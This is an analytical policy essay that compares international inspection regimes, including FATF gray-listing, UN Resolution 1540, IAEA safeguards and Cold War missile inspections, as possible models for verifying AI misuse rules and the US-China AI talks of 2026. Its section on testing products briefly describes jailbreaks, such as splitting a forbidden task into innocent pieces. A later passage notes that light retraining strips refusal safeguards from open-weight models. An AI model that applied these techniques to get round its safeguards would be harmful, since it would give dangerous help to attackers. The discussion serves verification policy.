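The most cited estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and used machine learning to choose which other economic conditions to hold constant. They estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

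That is a very large effect, and there is reason to doubt its exact size because countries aren't listed at random. A government that supervises its banks badly may be scaring investors in other ways, and a statistical method can adjust only for conditions that somebody has measured. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), a study of payment messages between banks by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, found more modest effects. The number of payments that gray-listed countries received from abroad fell by up to 10 percent, the number they sent did not change, and there was little sign of an effect on trade. The two studies measure different things, so they can both be right, but together they are much better evidence that listing hurts countries than they are for any particular estimate of the harm.

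The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that being listed by FATF made governments more likely to bring their terrorist-financing laws up to its standard, which she attributes to market pressure. Her evidence is better than any for resolution 1540 because researchers can compare the countries FATF lists with those it doesn't. Governments may also act before they are listed. According to the International Bar Association's *Tracking FATF compliance in North America*, Mexico amended its money-laundering law in July 2025 to fix some known deficiencies before its next evaluation, which is due for discussion in October 2026. But legal changes may not last. In the United States, a law that raised a FATF rating in 2024 had lost most of its reach a year later.

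### Who pays, and for what

Critics say that weak states bear most of the burden. The listing criteria count poor ratings, so a country with too few lawyers and supervisors can receive many at once, while a rich country with one very damaging gap can avoid being listed. The United States had far too few poor ratings to reach the numerical limits, although an anonymous American company is probably far more useful to a launderer than a badly supervised bank in a small economy.

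FATF accepted part of this when it changed its criteria in October 2024. As ThePrint quotes them, the new rules give priority for review to FATF members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion, up from $5 billion under the 2022 procedures. FATF (2024) added that it would not normally prioritize the least developed countries unless they posed a significant risk, and that those it did review could have two years to improve instead of one. It expected the reforms to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, responded in its *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that FATF should also hold the big international financial centers to higher standards. The American result two years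 later lends some support to his objection.

A separate complaint is that countries learn to pass the test. According to FATF figures reported by the trade site CoinGeek, 76 percent of countries were rated satisfactory on technical compliance, which means having the required laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. After a decade of evaluations, only 21 percent were rated satisfactory on effectiveness, which means showing that those laws work. FATF can answer that nobody would know about this gap if it rated only laws, and that its visits now focus mainly on results. That's a fair answer, though it defends how FATF measures countries more than the results they achieved.

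### Visits by the Counter-Terrorism Committee

The UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee also sends people to countries, but its method differs from FATF's. It oversees the order on terrorist financing that the Council issued after September 11, 2001, and its staff visit countries to see how they carry it out. According to the United Nations' *New Report*, a summary of that work, they made 46 visits from 2018 to 2021, 13 of them partly by video. By July 2021 they had visited some 114 states, and about 79 UN members had never received a visit.

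These visits need the host state's consent, and so does publication of the reports. The Committee shared its visit reports with other UN bodies for only 23 states that had agreed to a full or partial release. Its staff identified 705 priority needs for technical help in 42 recently visited states. But a government can decline a visit, and no bank will treat it differently for declining.

| Question | FATF evaluation | Counter-Terrorism Committee visit |
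|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | Five or six experts, mostly officials of other governments, then all FATF members | UN staff acting for the Security Council's members |
| What do they see? | Laws, cases and statistics from the country, comments from other governments, and interviews with officials and private firms | The host's work against terrorism, including gaps and needs for help |
| Where? | At desks abroad, then two or three weeks in the country, mostly in meeting rooms | In the host country, sometimes partly by video |
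| With whose consent? | The country agrees to take part, but staying out or blocking publication leads to a FATF review | The host agrees to the visit and to any release of the report |
| How often? | About every six years, with follow-up in between | Irregularly; many states have never had one |
| What follows a bad finding? | A roadmap and closer follow-up; in the worst cases a public listing that banks act on | Recommendations and help |

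The fourth row explains most of the difference between FATF and the 1540 Committee. Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, whereas no country has a legal duty to let FATF's assessors in. FATF's checks are still more intrusive, mainly because a government that ignores FATF risks trouble for its banks abroad, while one that ignores the 1540 Committee faces almost no consequences.

Russia has blocked a wider role for the 1540 experts, but it has no similar power over FATF, which suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. Governments also have a selfish reason to want the truth about one another's banks, since money stolen in one country can be laundered in another. They have a similar reason to want the truth about compliance with Resolution 1540, but markets don't penalize a country for a blank field in its 1540 matrix.

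Even so, FATF's assessors see little that a government would consider secret. They ask how many launderers went to prison and how often a regulator visits banks. The answers can embarrass a government but don't help a rival build anything. This makes the FATF model attractive to people who want an international body to certify national AI regulators, but it also limits where the model can be applied.

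## Rules against AI misuse and the talks of 2026

No international body yet checks whether states stop private people from misusing AI, though states already have part of that duty. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to forbid terrorists and criminals to make biological weapons, whether they learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. But the Council did not have AI companies in mind, and the resolution puts no specific duties on those that build, sell and publish models.

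### Stretching resolution 1540 to cover AI

The simplest way to extend the resolution would be to interpret its existing duty to control exports as covering AI. Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the UN's crime research institute, explains why licensing officials would struggle with that. They normally weigh what an item can do, where it is going, what the buyer wants it for, and who the buyer is. Kim thinks only the buyer's identity remains a good guide for AI.

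AI is more like a field of study than an item on a list. An engineer can use the same techniques to spot faults in ordinary factory machines and in equipment that makes controlled materials. In 2020 the United States tried to define one kind of sensitive AI software, used to analyze geospatial images, partly by its type of neural network. Ride-hailing services and other companies objected that the definition described a widely used technique.

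An official learns little from the buyer's stated purpose, because the buyer can retrain the software afterwards. Kim cites a study in which researchers adapted a surveillance model trained on daytime images to work at night, using only a set of infrared pictures. The destination also matters less, because software can be sent by email and a buyer can rent the necessary chips through the cloud.

That leaves the buyer, but governments disagree about which buyers are dangerous beyond the best-known terrorist groups. If one country refuses a license to a company in another, the second government may take it as a judgment on itself. Kim worries that the resolution would gradually change from a rule about private actors into a rule about states, as some governments feared when the Council debated it. This is a good objection to export controls on AI but a weaker one to the resolution's other duties.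 For example, a country can outlaw planning a biological attack with an AI system without keeping a list of controlled software.

The Council could also adopt a new rule on the 1540 pattern, with its own national reports. Judging by the existing matrix, a state would probably have to answer questions like these:

- Does the criminal law cover people who use AI to prepare a mass-casualty attack, and people who knowingly supply them with it?
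- Must developers keep their models from giving such help, and which agency can punish them if they don't?
- Must companies report serious incidents, and how quickly?
- Must firms that make DNA to order screen their customers?

Some governments could fill in several of these fields already. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists a California law that makes companies report critical safety incidents and a New York law with a deadline of about 72 hours. It also notes that China's frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. The American examples are state laws, so the US report would rely on laws the federal government did not pass. Many smaller countries have no AI developers to regulate and would be filling in another long form about a danger they associate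 with other countries. Several of them already make this complaint about the original resolution.

### Washington and Beijing, from January to November

Any misuse rule would mean little without the United States and China, where developers have built most of the leading models. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. In January 2026, four participants, who had no power to negotiate, published essays on non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan suggested that the two countries agree on common limits to what models will tell users about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise, Chan argued, malicious users will look for the least restrictive system in either country. Chan also wanted the governments to share information about people who had tried to misuse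 models, and to open hotlines in case a group disguised an attack as the work of either country.

The Chinese contributors were sympathetic but cautious. Qi Haotian preferred small steps, such as each country adopting similar safeguards in parallel. Zheng Lefeng thought cooperation was possible because the aim was "not to constrain each other's AI development", and hoped that a bilateral understanding would grow into UN rules on what states must do to prevent misuse. Of the four, Zheng came closest to proposing an AI equivalent of Resolution 1540, but did not describe a reporting duty.

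Michael O'Hanlon, an American, doubted that anyone could check much. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. His suggestions included screening people who want advanced DNA-synthesis tools and "societal verification" of what top scientists do. Watching individual scientists would be more intrusive than anything the 1540 Committee has tried, which suggests that checks can become very intrusive if they aim to find the misuse itself.

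Governments took up the subject in May, when President Trump visited Beijing. According to GCSP, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Such a protocol would be a misuse rule in the strict sense. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirming that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments, but he did not mention terrorists or a protocol. Neither statement described a way to check compliance.

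In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two countries were expected to hold their first AI talks under the Trump administration that September. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out American export controls on chips. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that on 24 September, the day he received President Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

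The summit still led both governments to announce a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. The White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The subject was now wider than misuse, since a serious incident could be an accident with a company's own model, with no terrorist involved.

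China and the US do not seem to have signed anything on AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, mentions one memorandum of understanding, on crisis communications between the two militaries, which the governments had agreed to sign later.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit to slowing development, and in September China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls for a slowdown, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)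 noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

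The most definite result came the next day, when Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The pledge covers the two countries' armed forces, not terrorists, and doesn't limit how powerful a model may be. Neither government has explained how it will work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

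The misuse protocol that Bessent described in May gave way to an incident channel in September and undefined guardrails in November, and none of them included a way to check compliance. The incident channel comes closest, but each government decides what to send through it, and outsiders learn even less from it than they would from a national report.

The two governments haven't agreed even to read each other's laws on AI and terrorism, which would have demanded almost nothing of them, so intrusiveness may not be the main obstacle to agreements on AI. Competition explains some of the difficulty. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters to them in competing with each other, which makes joint action difficult. Both governments may also have seen little point in checking a promise that each would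 keep for its own reasons.

### A European convention and a British proposal

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, has gone further on paper. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Signing does not bind them. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

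The convention requires each party to report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each party must also set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Foreign governments therefore receive a written account, while the country's own officials do any closer monitoring. The convention goes beyond misuse by private people, since it also covers public authorities' use of AI and the risks from companies' use of it.

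This is only weak evidence that states will also accept a light check on their own conduct, because the drafters left out the sensitive parts. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The convention also excludes national defense, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. Because the reports cover only what remains, they are easy for states to write.

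On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Only part of this concerns misuse. How intrusive the compact is will depend almost entirely on the independent checks. If each country appoints its own checkers, the compact will resemble the European convention. Checks by foreigners on unreleased models would be a step no government has yet accepted.

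### Reading laws and testing products

If states agreed to a misuse rule for AI, the least intrusive check would be to read their laws, as the 1540 Committee already does. This could establish that a country requires developers to build in safeguards and that some agency can fine them. To find out whether the agency ever issues fines, the parties could send assessors to interview its staff, as FATF does with bank supervisors. With either check, outsiders would learn how diligent the government is, but not how any model works.

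They could test the safeguards without asking the government. A tester opens an account with an AI company, as any customer can, and asks the model for help that it should refuse. Some requests are blunt, while others use *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Experts then judge whether any answers the model gives would help an attacker. The common limits Chan proposed would give testers in both countries the same list of things to look for.

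If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 failed attempts, the tester can be fairly sure that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed. But at a rate of exactly one in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 times still has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also invent tricks the tester did not try, and companies update their models, so last month's result may no longer apply.

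This kind of test barely intrudes on the state, because nobody crosses a border and the tester sees only what the company already sells to the public. A government could make testing difficult by blocking foreign customers, and the company could close testers' accounts or secretly give known testers a better-protected version. Testers also need to handle their results carefully, because publishing a collection of successful jailbreaks about pathogens would be dangerous.

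Testing products does not show who is misusing them. The company may know, since it holds the records of what its users typed. Chan's proposal to share information about malicious users would cover prompts, patterns of behavior and possible identities. This is sensitive because it means passing personal data, and perhaps intelligence, to a rival government that may define a malicious user differently. The two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, so such sharing is possible, but each would probably want to decide case by case what to hand over.

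### Testing before release

Testing a released product can only find a problem after customers have the model. To find it earlier, evaluators need access to the model before release. They measure how much the model could help an attacker, ideally with the safeguards switched off, since someone may eventually get around them. They compare this with what the attacker could do with a search engine and a library. The developer can use the results to add protections or delay the release.

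Several countries are moving this way, each with its own companies. GCSP describes an American executive order of June 2026 that tells federal agencies to design a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab's own framework, written with the organization Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release.

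An international check could build on these national tests in several ways, some of which would reveal much more than others. Governments could exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects the United States and China to do, without revealing anything about a particular model. They could also send each other certificates that a model had passed and accept them on trust. Or foreign evaluators could test the model themselves, which would show them how capable a rival's next product is before the rival's customers found out. Some American developers already admit private evaluators on agreed terms, but they are unlikely to be as willing to admit officials from Beijing, and Chinese companies are unlikely to be as willing to admit officials from Washington.

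By this point the misuse rule has become a limit on frontier development, though its purpose is still to stop terrorists. The table shows how the answers to the six questions change as this happens.

| Question | Reading laws | Testing products | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | A committee's experts, or anybody who can read the statute | Any skilled tester, including a foreign agency or a university | The developer's own government; in a stricter version, foreign evaluators |
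| What do they see? | Published laws and the state's own account | The answers that ordinary customers get | What an unreleased model can do, perhaps without its safeguards |
| Where? | Anywhere | Anywhere the company sells access | On the developer's premises or through a secure connection to its systems |
| With whose consent? | The state decides what to report, but its published laws are open to all | The state need not agree; the company can close an account | The developer's, unless a law compels it; foreign evaluators also need the state's |
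| How often? | One report, then updates | As often as testers like, ideally after each update | Before every major release |
| What follows a bad finding? | A question to the government or an offer of help | Bad publicity and pressure to repair the safeguards | A delay or extra protections, if the evaluators have the power to insist |

### Models that nobody can recall

The table assumes that a company can repair its product. That is true of a *closed* model, which runs on the company's own computers. If testers find a jailbreak, the company can quickly block it and ban the accounts that used it. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this, because copies are on machines all over the world and their owners decide whether to install a fix.

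Owners can also remove the safeguards. The retraining that worries Kim, in which a user adapts a finished model with a small amount of new data, works just as well for teaching a model to stop refusing harmful requests. It needs far less computing power than the original training, so inspectors counting chips would not notice it. Governments can test an open-weight model after release to learn what risks it poses, but they can't undo the release.

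The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a closed model released in January turned out to be dangerously good at breaking into computer networks, its developer could tighten the safeguards within days. But on Epoch's estimate, an open-weight model of similar skill would arrive in July or August, and anyone could download and alter it.

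Because the closed model comes first, testing it gives an early warning of what everybody will soon have, and software companies can use those months to fix the weaknesses it finds. This check takes little effort, but it works much better for software than for disease, because a company can patch a program in an afternoon and nobody can produce and distribute a new vaccine that fast.

To prevent the release itself, governments would need to agree on a level of danger above which nobody may publish a model's weights, and somebody would have to test each model before release. The burden would fall mainly on China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models. Beijing could argue, as Qi warned in January, that broad restrictions could raise barriers for poorer countries and widen the technological gap between them and the rich. American officials would be asking a competitor to give up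 one of its main advantages while the leading American companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, gave up little.

### How much the cheap checks would achieve

Defenders of misuse rules can reply that they don't need to go that far. Most people who misuse AI are probably not experts, and they use whatever product is popular and easy to use. As Chan notes, they can get some of the best models in the world for several hundred dollars. Decent laws and regular public tests of those products would stop many of these people, with almost no intrusion on sovereignty. This is plausible for fraud, extortion and routine hacking. But no one has measured how much harm such checks would prevent, and Chan's own argument limits the claim, because an attacker turned away by nine well-guarded systems can use the tenth.

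The reply is weakest for the harm that governments fear most, an engineered epidemic. A safeguard that stops nine in ten attempts at fraud prevents most of the harm, but a single successful attempt is enough to start an epidemic, and the attacker may well be patient enough to find an old open-weight model and retrain it. To be assured against this, a government has to know what a model can do before its weights become public, which is among the information that AI companies and their governments are least willing to share. A misuse rule with less intrusive checks is still worth having, but it leaves much of the case for more intrusive ones intact.

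## Nuclear inspections, the closest working example of intrusive checks

The 1540 Committee reads a country's laws to check whether it keeps nuclear material away from terrorists, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends people to measure the country's uranium to check whether it is making a bomb itself. Both deal with the same material, so the difference in method comes from whom they suspect. Limits on frontier AI would also apply to governments with a motive to cheat, and the IAEA runs the largest working system for checking such governments.

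### Accounts, seals and cameras

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other members promise not to make nuclear weapons, and each signs an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection. The agency calls this system *safeguards*.

According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, inspections start with a state reporting its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the report on site. They also compare each plant with the design information the state has submitted, to see whether anyone has built something not included in it.

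Most of the checking is bookkeeping. About once a year, a plant counts everything it holds, and inspectors work out how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

A factory that presses plutonium into reactor fuel might start the year with 200 kilograms, receive 800 and ship 790, which should leave 210. If the count finds 207, the missing 3 kilograms may be dust in the pipes, a weighing error or plutonium taken for a bomb. Inspectors compare the gap with the normal size of measurement errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 kilograms and nothing was diverted, a gap of 3 kilograms or more would appear about once in 40 years. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and measurement error would almost never produce a gap that large.

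Material accounts become less useful as plants grow. A factory that handled ten times as much plutonium with the same relative precision would have a standard deviation of 15 kilograms, so enough for a bomb could go missing without the accounts revealing it. The agency therefore also monitors the material between counts. Inspectors attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and they leave cameras running while they are away. Some instruments send their data directly to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), this equipment worked more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025.

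How often inspectors come depends on how quickly a state could get material for a bomb. Analysts list the possible routes, from diverting declared fuel to building a secret plant, and estimate how long each would take. Inspectors focus most on short routes and those that use the most dangerous materials. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that it aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month.

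### What Iraq hid

Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors spent nearly all their time on material that states had declared, and Iraq's declared material seemed to be in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with new powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research complex that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years, but they had seen only the parts where Iraq had declared nuclear material.

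Even exact accounts can't reveal material that nobody entered in them. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 states, approved a model agreement called the *Additional Protocol* to close this gap. A state that accepts it must also declare places that may hold no nuclear material, such as factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also swab surfaces and have a laboratory test the samples for traces of undeclared work. In return, the state may ask for *managed access*, which lets it hide commercial or military secrets, for instance by covering equipment, while inspectors still get the answer they came for.

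States can decline the protocol. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had it in force. The agency uses the wider access sparingly. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, inspectors used it 183 times that year, out of 3,011 inspections and other visits.

Even with the protocol, confidence takes years to build. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that for 2025 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, and that it was still evaluating another 63 states that had accepted the protocol.

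### Staff, money and effort

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other visits, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The visits cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, by the agency's count for 2024.

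The staff is small for this much work. Around 2022 the safeguards department had about 870 people, about 275 of whom regularly went to sites. In 2023 IAEA teams spent 14,302 days in the field, or roughly 52 days for each inspector and less than five days for each visit. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. This is less than €1 million for each state under safeguards, though still far more than the 1540 Committee has with its nine expert posts.

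Inspection effort is very uneven across countries. Ninety-nine states have so little nuclear material that a special protocol suspends most of the checks. In 13 of them, an outdated version of the protocol also suspends the state's duty to file an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about those countries. Such close checks are therefore feasible partly because most countries have little to check. The same would be true of frontier AI, which needs data centers that few countries have.

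### The exempt powers

The nuclear-weapon states have no duty under the treaty to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered to let the IAEA inspect facilities it selects, and may later withdraw material from safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the agency does not have access to every nuclear facility in these five countries. In 2024 it applied safeguards at ten selected facilities in the five countries combined, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency.

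The exemption does not rest on power alone. The treaty lets these states have bombs, so an inspector who found plutonium missing from an American plant would not have found anything forbidden. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both exempt, so frontier limits would have to open up states that nuclear inspectors mostly leave alone. The acceptance of IAEA inspectors in Japan, Brazil and Germany is good evidence that a proud industrial country can tolerate foreigners in its most sensitive plants, but poor evidence that the United States or China would.

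### North Korea's refusal

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in 1992 and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors took samples, and the laboratory results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation.

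In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, demanded a *special inspection* of both sites. This is the IAEA's strongest power, which it can use when a state's information and ordinary visits are not enough. North Korea replied that the sites were military and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the program for some years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

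Detection worked well in North Korea, where a few samples exposed a false declaration. But inspectors could not force their way in, and the governments that could have punished North Korea for refusing access preferred to negotiate. The IAEA does not appear to have demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since. Its *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" as a priority.

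### Iran in late 2026

Iran applied the Additional Protocol only voluntarily and stopped in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since, and the IAEA cannot say where its uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent is now. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium before the attack, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb explode. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten.

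Inspectors regained some access in Iran and then lost it. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that they had returned to many undamaged facilities by November 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA (2026) reported in June that all its inspection work in Iran had stopped that month. On 10 June the Board passed a resolution of concern by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The United States and Iran then reached an interim accord. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, believed the accord gave his inspectors access. Two days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let them in.

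*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only Iran's Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the IAEA Board's November meeting. The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

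The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its program, and urged the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Britain, France, Germany and the United States answered that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". The European Union added that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

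The Western governments have the better legal case, but Iran's fear has some basis, because a record of where a country keeps its uranium could help an attacker choose bombing targets as well as help inspectors. A register of data centers would carry the same risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposed form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. A government that took this proposal seriously would think carefully before disclosing the locations of its data centers.

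### Thirty Americans in Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much closer monitoring from each other than either has accepted from the IAEA. In a 1987 treaty they gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recounts that, under the treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way.

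Checking was difficult because the Soviet Union could keep another missile, the SS-25, that looked the same from the outside as the banned SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that experts built to tell the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors could use it to identify a banned missile without taking it apart.

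These inspectors worked for the rival government and were stationed at the factory almost continuously, which makes the arrangement more intrusive than anything the IAEA does. But they stayed at the gate and did not move freely through the workshops. Each side also accepted the inspectors knowing that its own were at the other's factory. IAEA inspections are not reciprocal in this way, because the countries inspected most get no comparable access to the nuclear-weapon states.

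Watching one gate has limits. The resident inspectors left in 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. China had never joined. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so the two countries that did most to invent this kind of inspection no longer have a treaty limiting their nuclear forces.

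### Who inspects whom

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used data from Uppsala University in Sweden to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished inspectors sent by the parties themselves from those employed by an international organization, either an existing one or one created by the treaty. Organizations supplied the inspectors for 47.4 percent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 4.9 percent in bilateral treaties, where the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases.

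Their explanation is that two governments can arrange to visit each other, but a hundred can't easily arrange thousands of mutual visits, and a neutral staff is harder to accuse of bias. They also found that organizations use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All ten clauses forbidding interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance came from bilateral treaties.

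The tenfold difference rests on three cases if every mechanism counts as either bilateral or multilateral. The percentages then fit only one split of the 99: 61 bilateral mechanisms, three of them with an organization's inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 of them with such inspectors. Mechanisms in the same treaty are also not independent of each other, and the data leave out any treaty that governments abandoned because they could not agree on inspection. The work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and it counts the arrangements that states wrote down without measuring how well they worked. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, but no member has ever done so.

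Despite these doubts, nuclear inspections offer two models for AI. A deal between only the United States and China would probably have each country's officials inspect the other, as at Votkinsk. A wider treaty would probably need an agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend creating a new one, with inspections triggered automatically by unusual computing patterns so that no government has to accuse another.

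### Uranium and chips

The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI have pointed to the IAEA as an example for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that they are mistaken. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Trained models can also be copied, unlike plutonium. A country's first bomb changes its position at once, whereas the advantage from AI grows gradually, so AI inspectors would have no natural quantity to look for like the 8 kilograms in the fuel factory.

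Other critics focus on measurement. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear checks rely on physical readings that trained people on both sides can confirm. Researchers can't yet examine a neural network and find equally conclusive evidence of the harm it might do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

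Supporters of the comparison reply that AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and that a few firms dominate their design and manufacture. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that the industry is concentrated but expects that to change. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China, the likelihood that Chinese firms will catch up, and better algorithms that get more from each chip.

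Copying is a serious problem for anyone trying to restrict who can use existing models. It matters much less for a cap on training, because building a more powerful model still takes a great many chips. Smuggled chips threaten a cap only if someone gathers a large number of them. Better algorithms are a bigger problem because, as Finke noted, models would keep improving under a cap.

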